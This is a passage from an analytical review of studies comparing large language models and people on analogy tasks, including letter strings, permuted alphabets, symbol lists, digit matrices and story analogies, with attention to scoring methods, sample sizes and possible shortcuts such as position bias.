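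People and models also misapplied rules in different ways. People mostly used a rule from the test on the wrong problem, such as adding a letter when they should have replaced one. The models made a wider range of mistakes, such as reversing the target, and GPT-4 also wrote answers that were too long. The procedure may explain part of this difference. Each person solved 14 problems of mixed types in one sitting and could carry a rule over from an earlier problem, whereas the models received each problem in a separate prompt.

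These percentages are shares of errors, and the models made about twice as many errors as people did. If we apply the shares to the overall scores on zero-generalization problems, alternative rules account for about 9 per cent of all human answers, 12 per cent of GPT-4's and 3 per cent of GPT-3's. GPT-4 therefore seems to have used alternative rules about as often as people did, but made many more mistakes of other kinds.

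By the same arithmetic, counting alternative rules as correct would raise people's score from 75 to about 85 per cent, GPT-4's from 45 to about 57, and GPT-3's from 49 to about 52. These figures are rough, because Lewis and Mitchell didn't sample the models' errors in proportion to how often they occurred. But even if the true share of GPT-4's errors that followed alternative rules were twice as high, its score would reach only about 69 per cent, below people's score under strict marking. Strict scoring therefore doesn't explain the gap between people and these models.

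### Similar error rates and similar reasoning

Lenient scoring makes a much bigger difference for GPT-4 with code execution. In the preprint, Webb and colleagues classified 23 of its 50 errors (46 per cent) as valid alternative rules. Counting these as correct would raise its score from 70 to 93 out of 120. They concluded that code execution leads GPT-4 to make "more human-like errors". In the published article, they put the share at 38 per cent, close to the 39 per cent that Lewis and Mitchell found for people.

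The match between 38% and 39% is weaker evidence than it looks. With about 50 errors, the margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points either way, so such close agreement is partly luck. The human figure also comes from a different experiment, which included the ordinary alphabet and symbols and had no problems at interval 2. Webb and colleagues had 196 people solve problems from the same set they gave GPT-4, and classifying their errors would have made a better comparison.

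The mix of problems matters even more. In the preprint, 22 of the 23 alternative-rule errors came from "fix sequence" and "sort".

| Transformation | GPT-4's errors with code | Errors that follow an alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fix sequence | 20 | 16 |
| Sort | 14 | 6 |
| The other four together | 16 | 1 |

Code execution removed many of GPT-4's errors on transformations other than "fix sequence" and "sort", where its mistakes rarely follow a valid alternative rule. "Fix sequence" and "sort" made up two thirds of the remaining errors, which raised the overall share of alternative rules. Lewis and Mitchell's sample of model errors gave the six transformations roughly equal weight. Weighting the preprint's results the same way lowers the share for GPT-4 with code from 46 to about 25 per cent, close to the 22 per cent that Lewis and Mitchell found for GPT-4 without code. The numbers are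 small, but code seems to have changed which problems GPT-4 got wrong more than how it got them wrong.

Even an exact match in rates would not show that people and GPT-4 reason alike. Two solvers could both use alternative rules in 39 per cent of their errors but use different rules on different problems, and their other errors could differ completely. In nine of its 27 other errors with code, GPT-4 extended a sequence by one place when the source showed two.

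A better test would check whether the model and people give the same wrong answers to the same problems. The correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' in 2023 shows only that similar problems were hard for both. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* proposes comparing errors and response times as well as accuracy. It treats a match in performance as only one of three criteria, because a system can produce human-like output by a completely different process.

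### The people in the comparison

The human scores come from groups that differed in their motivation, preparation and workload.

| Participants | Problems each | Reward | Attention checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 UCLA undergraduates | 28 | course credit | none reported |
| 121 University of Washington undergraduates | 18 | extra course credit | none reported |
| 263 people on Prolific (Lewis and Mitchell) | 14 | $7 | two; four people failed |
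| 196 people on Prolific (Webb and colleagues) | 6 | $3 | one; everyone passed |

Lewis and Mitchell's participants were the most carefully selected. All were native English speakers living in one of six countries, with a perfect approval record from earlier work on Prolific. Participants' pay also depended on the attention checks, which gave them more reason to concentrate than students near the end of 28 puzzles who would get course credit regardless.

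This may be why Lewis and Mitchell's participants outscored the UCLA students on zero-generalization problems, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that either the procedure or the pool of participants caused the difference. The Washington students, who also worked for credit, scored only slightly higher than those at UCLA.

An average also hides large differences between people. In their 2023 paper, Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 beat the average student on digit matrices, but one student solved every problem. They also report that people's scores varied widely on letter strings. They placed GPT-3 within the human range in its weaker prompt formats because it scored within one standard deviation of the average. With such a wide spread, this is a generous standard, since a solver who does worse than five people in six can still meet it if scores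 follow a bell curve.

Short tests widen the spread of human scores further, because some of the apparent variation in ability is chance. UCLA students had only six problems at each level of generalization, so one more right answer raised a student's score at that level by 17 percentage points. Even if every student had a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, their scores at one level would have a standard deviation of about 20 points.

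### Which people set the human level

Whether a model outscores people can depend on which people are tested. GPT-3 had outscored the UCLA students on ordinary letter strings, but in 2024 Lewis and Mitchell concluded that GPT models do worse than people on average, even with the usual alphabet. GPT-3's scores on the original problems had hardly changed, but Lewis and Mitchell's human participants did better than the UCLA students. The "fictional alphabet" sentence in Lewis and Mitchell's prompts may also have lowered the models' scores.

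The claim that GPT-4 reaches human level with code also depends on which people it is compared with. At interval 1, it solved 40 of 60 problems (67 per cent). Lewis and Mitchell's participants averaged 75 per cent across their alphabets, but 60 problems are too few to show that GPT-4 was really worse. At interval 2, it solved 30 of 60, matching people who had had little preparation. It might not have matched the better-prepared Washington students, who did about as well at that interval as on ordinary problems.

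The right group of people to compare a model with depends on the claim. Undergraduates are a fair standard for the claim that a model does as well as college students on a particular test. Claims about the human capacity for analogy are better tested with people who understand the task and are paying attention, because a bored student's mistakes are weak evidence of the limits of that capacity.

Webb and colleagues' own argument about auxiliary demands supports this. If a model's failure to count isn't a failure of analogy, then a person's lapse of attention isn't one either. Excusing only the model's errors makes "human level" too easy to reach.

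### Children, adults and models

Hodel and West conclude that comparing a model's score with people's can neither support nor refute the claim that the model can reason by analogy. They base this on the example of children, who would score below adults but can clearly reason by analogy. For the sake of argument, they assume that human standards apply to language models, though they don't accept this.

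The example is a good reason not to infer from a lower score that an ability is missing, including in the critics' own results. But it doesn't show that a high score is no evidence of ability. To support that claim, Hodel and West need their separate argument about training data.

Their conclusion is also too strong. We know that children can reason by analogy partly because they solve problems that would be hard to solve otherwise, and this is good evidence whether or not adults do better. The same is true of models. A solver has almost no chance of guessing the right letter string, so a score of 50 per cent on unfamiliar problems needs an explanation even if people score 90 per cent.

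Human scores still help to interpret a model's success or failure. If almost nobody gave the intended answer to a problem, the problem was probably unclear, and a model's failure on it would mean little. Hodel and West use their students' scores in this way, but they also cite the contrast between GPT-3's failures and people's steady performance to reject the idea that GPT-3 has developed human-like mechanisms. If human comparisons were irrelevant to the ability, this contrast would be weaker evidence than they suggest.

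### Comparing each solver with itself

One way to avoid many of these difficulties is to measure how much each solver's accuracy changes between the familiar and altered versions of a task. *Reasoning or Reciting* does this with its counterfactual tasks. A careless group of people could score equally low on both versions, which would still show that the alteration made no difference to them.

The experiments differ in how well they support this comparison. Each of Hodel and West's students solved problems in every condition given to people, so differences between students largely cancel out. In their first experiment, Lewis and Mitchell gave each person two randomly chosen alphabets and a symbol alphabet, which allows some comparisons within the same person. Webb and colleagues used separate groups for the two intervals and tested neither people nor GPT-4 with code on the ordinary alphabet.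 Their experiment can therefore show that GPT-4 with code scored about as well as people in a permuted alphabet, but not whether permuting the alphabet lowered its score.

Even with the right conditions, the size of a change depends on how we measure it. Suppose one solver's accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent and another's from 50 to 40. Both lose ten percentage points. The second loses a larger share of its accuracy, a fifth against a ninth. But the first solver's odds of a right answer fall further, from nine to four, while the second's fall from one to two thirds. A claim that one solver is more robust than another is safest when it holds on all three measures, as it would if people's accuracy stayed the same while a model's fell sharply.

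A solver's scores on the original and altered problems also can't show whether the altered ones require more of it. Showing that takes other evidence, such as human scores or, more directly, comprehension checks on the model itself.

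## Symbols, digit matrices and other changes of domain

Like a permuted alphabet, an invented list of symbols removes the help of a familiar order, but it has no well-known order to interfere. The models' low scores on symbols therefore suggested that reverting to the ordinary alphabet was not their only difficulty, though those scores came from only a few simple problems.

Lewis and Mitchell wrote two sets of symbol problems.

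| | No generalizations | One generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 40 | 420 |
| Symbol lists | two, with 10 symbols each | seven, with 15 symbols each |
| Transformations | successor and predecessor | any of the six, chosen at random |
| People | about as accurate as with letters | much less accurate than with letters |
| Models | less accurate than with any permuted alphabet | very low accuracy |

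With 40 simple problems, the margin of error can be as large as 15 percentage points. The set also leaves out "extend sequence" and "remove redundant letter", the problem types on which models came closest to people, so part of the drop from permuted letters to symbols could come from the mix of problems. A fairer comparison would be between the symbol scores and scores on successor and predecessor problems in permuted letters.

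The prompt format may also have hurt performance. Lewis and Mitchell put each string in square brackets, as in the 2023 experiment. Stevenson and colleagues compared five formats on newer models and found that square brackets worked well for letters but less well for symbols, which they attributed to the brackets being symbols themselves.

The larger set has a better balance of problems, but people also did badly on it, so it can't show a weakness specific to models. It does show that people can do worse with an unfamiliar order once a problem has another complication, perhaps because a reversed run of symbols, unlike l k j i, is hard to recognize without checking the list. People's steady performance with new alphabets has therefore been shown only on the simple problems.

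### Children, adults and four models

The fullest comparison across alphabets is *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, which had "people" in place of "children" in its title when it first appeared in 2024. It distinguishes near transfer, to a domain that resembles the original on the surface, from far transfer, to one that shares only its abstract relations. The Greek alphabet served for near transfer and a list of keyboard symbols for far transfer. The same five puzzles appeared in all three alphabets. The simplest was:

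| Alphabet | Source | Target | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | a b → a c | g h | g i |
| Greek | α β → α γ | ζ η | ζ θ |
| Symbols | * @ → * % | ~ $ | ~ { |

In the symbol list, % comes after @ and { comes after $, so the last item moves forward one place in every version.

Stevenson and colleagues tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a school in the Netherlands, 62 adults recruited on Prolific, and four models from 2024. They ran each model about 55 times on shifted versions of the puzzles to match the number of people. The children worked on tablets after spoken instructions that called the Greek letters and symbols a "secret code". The table shows percentage accuracy.

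| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

With the ordinary alphabet, GPT-4o did about as well as the adults, and Llama wasn't far behind. With symbols, all four models scored below the children. The children had made many mistakes with the ordinary alphabet, but their scores stayed level with symbols, so their advantage was in applying the same skill to unfamiliar material rather than in being more skilled.

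The models' Greek results are hard to explain by unfamiliarity with the alphabet's order. The children saw Greek letters, which were mostly new to them, but the models received the letters' names ("alpha", "beta" and so on) because they could list the alphabet in that form when asked. GPT-4o still lost 22 percentage points, so being able to recite an alphabet evidently wasn't enough for it to use that alphabet in analogies as reliably as the ordinary one.

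Practice may have partly hidden how much harder the new alphabets were for people, since they met the same five rules in the same order each time. The models had a similar opportunity to learn, because each prompt included their earlier questions and answers. In a smaller test on symbols, removing this history raised Llama's accuracy from 20 to 43 per cent and Gemma's from 4 to 20, but lowered Claude's from 40 to 20. All four models still did better with the ordinary alphabet than with symbols.

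Stevenson and colleagues also tried ordering the symbols by their Unicode values, the numbers that computers use to identify characters. Claude's accuracy rose from 40 to 72 per cent, the same as its score on Greek in that test, and Gemma's rose from 4 to 36. GPT-4o stayed at 60, and Llama rose only from 20 to 28. Judging by the standard errors, each figure is based on about 25 answers, so the smaller changes mean little, but Claude's is hard to dismiss as chance.

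Tables of characters in Unicode order are common in programming documents, so the reordered list was probably not new to the models. Claude's improvement is what we would expect if it had learned this order in training. An invented list of symbols may therefore also cause some interference, because it contradicts both the symbols' order in character tables and their order along the top row of the keyboard. This interference should be much weaker than the alphabet's.

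The models also made errors that people didn't. Between 5 and 21 per cent of each model's answers were literal, such as g c for the simplest puzzle, while neither the adults nor the children gave any answers of this kind. Counting literal answers as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 65 to 78 per cent, above the children's 66, and Gemma's from 38 to 59. Stevenson and colleagues don't report these answers separately for each alphabet, so it isn't clear how much of the models' decline on unfamiliar symbols comes from choosing a different rule.

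Claude's most common error was to apply only one of the two rules a puzzle required, for example repeating a letter without advancing it. Children also do this when a problem has more parts than they can handle. But the children's wrong answers were usually further from the expected string than the models', possibly because some children had stopped treating the puzzle as an analogy.

Stevenson and colleagues show that the models they tested, answering at once, lost accuracy where eight-year-olds didn't. That finding is narrower than their conclusion, which agrees with an earlier claim that robust analogical transfer is uniquely human. They limited each answer to ten tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), which left no room to work through a problem. Larger models also did markedly better on symbols than smaller ones from the same developers, which is a reason to expect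 that the scores of 2024 models won't hold for later ones.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* cites a comparison in which models were about as accurate as children aged 7 to 12 on word analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" The models succeeded largely by picking a word closely associated with C. Letter strings and symbols lack such associations, which is one reason to prefer them for testing relational reasoning.

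### A grid of digits

If the trouble with letters is that alphabets are common on the web, another solution is to build a task that nobody has seen. For the 2023 study, Webb and colleagues invented digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices with digits in place of figures. Each problem is a three-by-three grid with the last cell empty, and the solver has to work out the rules from the other eight cells.

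Three kinds of rule govern most of the grids. Under a constant rule, the same digit fills a row or column. Under a "distribution of three" rule, the same three digits appear in every row, in a different order each time. Under a progression rule, the digits rise or fall by one or two. Some grids combine two or three rules, each applying to a different position in the cell. A separate group of logic problems uses set operations. In an "or" problem, for example, one cell in each row contains every digit found in the other two.

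Combining two of Lewis and Mitchell's single-rule examples gives this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 2 | 5 3 | 6 4 |
| Row 2 | 5 3 | 6 4 | 2 5 |
| Row 3 | 6 4 | 2 5 | ? |

1. The left-hand digits are 2 5 6 in the first row and 5 6 2 in the second, so each row uses the same three digits.
2. The third row already has 6 and 2 on the left, so the missing left-hand digit is 5.
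3. The right-hand digits rise by one along each row, so 4 and 5 lead to 6.
4. The answer is 5 6.

GPT-3 did better than 40 UCLA students on every type of problem. The odds ratio in its favour was 1.88 when solvers generated the answer (95 per cent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.91) and 6.27 when they chose it from a list. Across 32 subtypes, GPT-3's accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39, much more weakly than on letter strings.

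Webb and colleagues also found that the same features made problems harder for both students and GPT-3. Among two-rule problems, including a progression rule multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.41 for students and 0.07 for GPT-3. In logic problems, scrambling the digits within cells so that matching digits no longer lined up multiplied the odds by 0.52 for students and 0.06 for GPT-3. GPT-3 looks far more sensitive to these changes, but part of the difference may come from its higher starting accuracy. A fall from 98 to 78 per cent gives an odds ratio of 0.07, while a fall from 80 to 62 per cent gives 0.41.

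### What a new task shows

The novelty of the digit matrices is Webb and colleagues' best evidence against the view that GPT-3 only reproduced answers it had seen. But the matrices can still contain familiar patterns. Their rules come from a test first published in 1938, and a solver can complete many rows by copying a repeated digit or supplying the missing one. Tables and program code contain many patterns like these.

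In their reply to the critics, Webb and colleagues add that the matrices involve "counterfactual reorderings" of the digits 1 to 9. This makes the task sound more like a permuted alphabet than it is. The digits appear in unusual sequences, such as 5 6 2, but no rule requires treating 2 as the number after 6. Only the progression rules depend on the order of the digits, and they use the ordinary order. GPT-3's success is therefore evidence that it could find rules in an unfamiliar layout, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 could use an unfamiliar order.

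In Raven's original test, the solver also has to pick out the shapes in a picture and separate their size, colour and position. A digit matrix presents these features already separated, so GPT-3 received what Webb and colleagues call "pseudo-symbolic inputs". They found that students made errors on digit matrices at about the same rate as 80 people who had taken a picture test, and inferred that both versions probably engage the same core reasoning. That inference is reasonable for people, who interpret simple pictures with little effort. Interpreting the picture may be the harder part for a machine, so success with digits doesn't mean that it could solve Raven's test.

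### Symbols in the grid and a blank in the wrong place

Lewis and Mitchell changed the matrices in two ways. In one variant, they replaced the digits with symbols. In the other, they kept the digits but put the blank in a randomly chosen cell, as in this grid, where the answer is 8:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 8 | ? | 8 |

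They recruited 301 people on Prolific, each of whom solved ten problems of a single kind. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because GPT-3 was no longer available.

| | Original | Symbols | Blank moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

Symbols made almost no difference to people or models overall, although the models did slightly worse on logic problems. This need not contradict the letter-string results. Symbols have no inherent order, so Lewis and Mitchell had to leave out the progression problems, and the remaining rules require only that the solver can tell whether two items are the same. In Stevenson and colleagues' simplest analogies, models likewise repeated an unfamiliar symbol easily but had trouble moving along the list. These results suggest that unfamiliar symbols caused the models trouble mainly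 when a rule depended on the symbols' order.

Moving the blank had a much larger effect. GPT-4 was about ten percentage points more accurate than people on the original problems, but 29 points less accurate when the blank was moved. People's accuracy rose slightly, but different people solved the two kinds of problem, so the rise may only reflect who was in each group.

The models' drop in performance could have a fairly superficial cause. A language model writes from left to right, so when the blank is in the last cell, it can solve the problem by continuing the text. When the blank is anywhere else, the model has to read to the end of the grid and then answer a question about an earlier cell. This looks like an auxiliary task demand that comes from how the model produces text and is nearly absent for a person looking at a grid.

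Lewis and Mitchell tested whether the models could find the blank. They put it in each of the nine cells of a very simple grid in turn and asked for its position. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times. With only nine trials, a model that found the blank 72 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts. Stronger evidence is that both models fell to almost exactly the same accuracy, even though GPT-3.5 was worse at finding the blank. If finding the blank had been the main obstacle, GPT-3.5 should have fallen further.

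A solver that has found the gap may still have to apply the rule in reverse. If a row reads blank, 3, 4, the solver has to step back from 3 to 2, and models also had trouble with backward steps in letter strings. In an "or" problem where the third cell normally combines the first two, the solver has to remove digits to fill a blank first cell. A constant row like 8, blank, 8 needs no such reversal. GPT-4's accuracy on constant rows alone would help distinguish trouble with the layout from trouble with reversing rules, but Lewis and Mitchell report results by number of rules, not by type. The models did substantially worse at every number of rules and on logic problems too.

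Moving the blank is a fair test of the 2023 claim by Webb and colleagues that GPT-3 has a strong capacity for abstract pattern induction, because someone who has worked out the rule of a grid can normally fill any cell. If the newer models applied a rule much better in the last cell than elsewhere, much of their success on the original problems depended on being able to continue a sequence. Not all of it did, since both models still solved nearly half the problems with the blank moved.

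It is harder to tell whether GPT-4 lacked the abstract rule or only a way of applying it. Lewis and Mitchell asked for the answer alone, so the models couldn't rewrite the grid first. An experiment could remove this extra demand by swapping rows or columns until the gap is in the last cell. Constant and distribution-of-three rules still hold after such a swap. In the example above, exchanging the second and third columns turns the last row into 8, 8, blank. If a model could solve the rearranged problems but not the originals, its difficulty would be with the layout. The case for an auxiliary demand would be stronger if the model could also rearrange the problems itself when allowed to write out its work before answering.

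### From words to strings of characters

GPT-3's success on the "cold cool warm" problems involved carrying a change in letters over to words. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, by Sam Musker and colleagues, tests transfer in the other direction, from the meanings of words to strings of letters and symbols. In one problem, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver must find what goes with "oval". The answer is c c, because an oval is a stretched circle just as a rectangle is a stretched square.

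Musker and colleagues gave these problems, and a second set described below, to several models and 194 people, mostly undergraduates at Brown University. Each person or model attempted four related problems in a row and saw the correct answer after each. On the basic version, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 405B did not differ significantly from people. This is weak evidence that they did equally well, because only 18 people took this version and the best estimates put the models' odds of a right answer at about half of people's.

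GPT-3 did worse, matching the intended answer about half the time. Musker and colleagues suggest that earlier claims of human-level analogy may therefore have been premature. But they used text-davinci-002, an earlier version than Webb and colleagues used in 2023, so they did not directly test the original claim.

A solver can answer the "oval" problem without reading the words, by noticing that the capitals turn into small letters. To prevent this, Musker and colleagues wrote problems such as:

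| Word | String |
|---|---|
| pants | H # H |
| glove | X # X |
| torso | V |
| foot | Z |
| head | M |
| shirt | V # V |
| hat | ? |

For example, if the torso is V and the shirt that covers it is V # V, then the hat that covers the head, M, is M # M. Someone who looks only at the strings can see that a single letter needs a matching string like V # V, but can't tell which letter, and would be right about a quarter of the time. People and Claude 3 both gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4 and Llama did so about 35 per cent of the time, not far above the rate expected from the strings alone. Claude 3's score is good evidence that at least one model used the relation between the words.

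Other changes affected the models much more than people. When Musker and colleagues kept the word and string pairs of the basic problems but listed them in a scrambled order, people did as well as before. Claude 3's odds of a right answer fell to about a sixth of people's, GPT-4's to about a fifth and Llama's to about a tenth. As with the moved blank, only the layout had changed, not the rule. Counting is an unlikely explanation, since the strings were not longer or more complicated than before.

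Unrelated words also lowered accuracy. With the words removed, people and GPT-4 completed the strings correctly about 90 per cent of the time and Claude 3 about 80 per cent. With random words such as "banana" and "fireplace" beside the strings, people scored only about 15 percentage points below their level on the basic problems, while Claude 3 fell by about 50 points and GPT-4 by as much as 60. People seem to have noticed that the words were useless and ignored them. But when only the last word was out of place, as when "lime" replaced "oval", people's accuracy was about 50 points lower than with no words.

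*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* cites this study in arguing that if superficial changes of wording alter a model's mapping, stable relational roles don't govern it. This argument fits the scrambled pairs fairly well, but it is too sweeping for Claude 3, which did as well as people at matching each garment to the right part of the body in the clothing problems.

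In Musker and colleagues' second set of problems, the strings depend on properties of the things named. A horse might go with four asterisks, an ant with six exclamation marks and a chicken with two exclamation marks. The number of characters is the number of legs, and asterisks are for mammals, so "human" goes with two asterisks. The solver has to pick out these two properties from everything it knows about animals.

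| What determines the string | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One category, such as mammal or not | 70% | 70% |
| Two properties, such as gender and generation | 40% | 70% |
| A number, such as legs | 60% | 20–30% |
| A number and a category | 50% | 20–30% |

GPT-4 did better than people when it had to combine gender and generation, but much worse when it had to write one character for each leg. Musker and colleagues found that it also failed to produce the right number of characters in a simpler check, where it didn't have to relate a word's properties to a string. This is independent evidence that trouble with counting explains the errors. There was no such evidence for permuted alphabets, where GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people in any of the four conditions, so the difficulty with numbers was a limitation of GPT-4 rather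 than of language models in general.

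## Story analogies, answer order and wording

In a story problem, the solver reads a source story and two other stories, then says which of the two is the better analogy. The task involves no alphabet and no counting. Webb and colleagues used these problems in 2023 to test whether GPT-3 was sensitive to how events cause one another. Students clearly beat GPT-3 on these problems, but not on the other three kinds in the paper.

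### The same events with different causes

The 18 source stories come from *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, a 1993 psychology paper by Dedre Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus. Each source comes with two candidate stories that contain much the same events, but only one shares the source's causal structure. In one problem, the source is about a mule called Julius who finds some pears, and both candidates are about a girl called Cindy in a record shop.

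| Source | Correct candidate | Incorrect candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Julius thinks the pears look rotten | Cindy thinks the records look bad | Cindy wants the records |
| He decides to get some and see if he is right | She decides to buy them and see if she is right | She can't afford them |
| He can't reach them | She can't afford them | She is disappointed, but gets over it |
| He is disappointed | She is disappointed | She decides that the records are probably boring |

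Both candidate stories include a low opinion of the records, a price that is too high and a disappointment. In the correct story, Cindy's low opinion makes her want to test it, as the mule's does. In the incorrect one, the low opinion comes last and consoles her for what she can't have.

This is a far analogy, because a girl in a record shop has little in common with a hungry mule. Each source also has a pair of near candidates, whose characters resemble those in the source. For a story about a hawk who gives some of her feathers to a hunter, the near candidates are about an eagle and a sportsman, while the far candidates are about a country that sells computers to a hostile neighbour.

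### What the 2023 study found

Fifty-four UCLA undergraduates each judged nine near and nine far problems, and could also answer that both candidates were equally analogous. GPT-3 judged every near and far problem twice, once with the candidates in each order, for a total of 72 comparisons. The students did much better (odds ratio for GPT-3 0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.63), and 15 of them made no mistakes.

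GPT-3 was reliably above chance on near analogies (P = 0.0039) but not on far ones (P = 0.065). These P values correspond to 27 and 24 right answers out of 36. Webb and colleagues set chance at 50 per cent. They call this conservative, because choosing at random among the three possible answers would be right only a third of the time. GPT-3's 67 per cent on far analogies is therefore weak evidence that it had some ability, rather than evidence that it had none.

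Webb and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on the same problems through the ChatGPT website. It was nearly perfect on near analogies and reliably above chance on far ones, where it got 27 of 36 comparisons right. That was only three more than GPT-3, so the far results alone don't show that GPT-4 was better. They nevertheless predicted that larger models would become more sensitive to causal relations.

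The paper also reports a test of whether a story helps GPT-3 solve a problem. A doctor has to destroy a tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to destroy it would also damage healthy tissue. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 missed this solution at first, but found it after reading about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the prompt also included two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 missed the solution again until it was told to consider the earlier stories, and people show the same pattern.

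This was an informal demonstration without scores. GPT-3 could name the journal and year of the original study, so it may have relied on simple recall, but it also succeeded with less well-known stories, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Putting the right story second

A solver that prefers the first candidate can still score fairly well on average over both orders. Lewis and Mitchell noticed such a preference in the 2023 data for GPT-4. They then gave the 18 far analogies to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and to people on Prolific. Each person judged six problems and earned an extra dollar for every right answer.

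| | Right story first | Right story second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solver that always picks the first story | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 50% |
| GPT-4, tested by Webb and colleagues | 16 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 75% |
| GPT-4, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |
| People, tested by Lewis and Mitchell | 78% | 78% | 78% |

In the second test, GPT-4 was right about all 18 stories when the correct candidate came first, but only 13 when it came second. For the other five, it either switched to the wrong story or called the two equally good.

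A solver can have a position bias like this and still be sensitive to causal structure. Suppose it judges how well each candidate matches the source and gives a small bonus to the one it read first. The bonus changes the answer only when the two candidates seem about equally good. Like GPT-4, such a solver would strongly favor the right story in most problems but depend on order in the hardest few. The bias is still a defect, because the order of the candidates has nothing to do with the analogy.

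The evidence for the bias is moderately strong. If order made no difference, all five changes would go in the same direction about one time in 16. The earlier data leaned the same way, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both tests used the same 18 stories. The comparison with people is also slightly uneven, because GPT-4 is more like a single participant who answered every question. Some people may favour the first story and others the second, and these preferences would cancel out in an average over 240 people.

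Despite its position bias, GPT-4 had a higher average than Lewis and Mitchell's participants, and even in the less favourable order it was only about six percentage points behind them. The UCLA students had done better than those participants, averaging about 85 per cent on far analogies according to Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*. On letter strings, however, the Prolific participants had outscored the students, so neither group is consistently harder to match.

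### Rewording the right story

Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct candidate often follows the source story sentence by sentence. Each of the six sentences in the correct story about Cindy has a counterpart in the story about Julius, while the incorrect story arranges its events differently. A solver could therefore choose correctly by picking the story that reads more like the source, without considering causes.

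To test this, they reworded the correct candidates and left the incorrect ones unchanged. Cindy's story became three sentences, in which she sees some records she is curious about, doubts they are any good but wants to buy them to find out, and sadly can't afford them.

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31 of 36 (86%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| People | 564 of 720 (78%) | 503 of 720 (70%) |

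After rewording, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points and people's by 8.5. Out of 36 answers, GPT-4 got five fewer right, and a drop of 8.5 points would have meant three fewer. The evidence that rewording hurt GPT-4 more than people is therefore a difference of two answers.

Rewording may not have hurt GPT-4 at all. Its score dropped 14 points, but with 36 answers to each version, the margin of error on that drop is about 18 points either way. This calculation treats the answers as independent, though they come from only 18 stories, each shown in two orders. Researchers would need roughly 850 independent answers from GPT-4 to each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size between GPT-4's drop and people's, even if the human scores were exact. Lewis and Mitchell acknowledge that 18 stories are too few to settle the question.

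The drop in human accuracy is much clearer because it comes from 720 answers to each version. People may have been using the sentence-by-sentence similarity too. But rewording only one candidate could also have made the problems misleading, if the incorrect story now read more like the source than the correct one. Rewording both candidates would avoid this.

Inani and colleagues tested how well a solver could do by relying on overall resemblance alone. They used BERT, an older language model, to convert each story into a list of numbers that reflects its wording and meaning, then chose the candidate whose numbers were closest to the source's. This procedure was right for 78 per cent of the 18 problems, the same as the average for Lewis and Mitchell's participants. The two candidates' similarity scores were often close, and how easy a problem was for BERT was almost unrelated to how easy it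 was for people (the correlation was −0.03). Still, a score of around 80 per cent on these stories doesn't show that a solver compared their causes.

### Published stories and familiar fables

Neither of these controls fully deals with the possibility that the models had seen the problems before.

| Possible shortcut | What would test it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first candidate | Both orders | GPT-4 showed a bias, but was right in both orders on 13 of 18 problems |
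| Choosing the candidate that reads most like the source | Rewording | GPT-4 and people both scored lower, with too few stories to compare the size of the drops |
| Remembering the published problems | New stories | The 18 stories can't settle it |

The stories have been in print since 1993, and a later paper included them in a downloadable supplement. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 to complete partial stories and found no sign that it had memorized them. GPT-4 changed five answers when the order of the candidate stories changed, which also suggests that it hadn't simply memorized the correct ones, because a model that had memorized them would choose the same story in either order.

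Familiarity could also make some of the problems harder, because several incorrect candidates have the plot of a well-known fable. Cindy decides that the records she can't afford are probably boring, much as Aesop's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. In the incorrect near candidate for the story about the hawk, an eagle gives away her feathers and is killed by a bolt that carries them, another plot from Aesop.

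In another source story, a mockingbird sings all summer and then offers a squirrel a song, hoping to get some seeds. The squirrel refuses because she dislikes his singing. In the correct candidate, a mother refuses her son a loan because she thinks his gift is junk. In the incorrect one, she is already annoyed that he has been wasting his time while she worked, which is close to the moral of "The Ant and the Grasshopper". Inani and colleagues identify this as one of four problems that were unusually hard for models compared with people.

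A solver that recognized the fable behind a source story might favor the candidate with the fable's moral, much as a solver might revert to the ordinary alphabet when the prompt gives a new one. This is only a conjecture, since people know these fables too, but researchers could test it by comparing these problems with ones not based on familiar fables.

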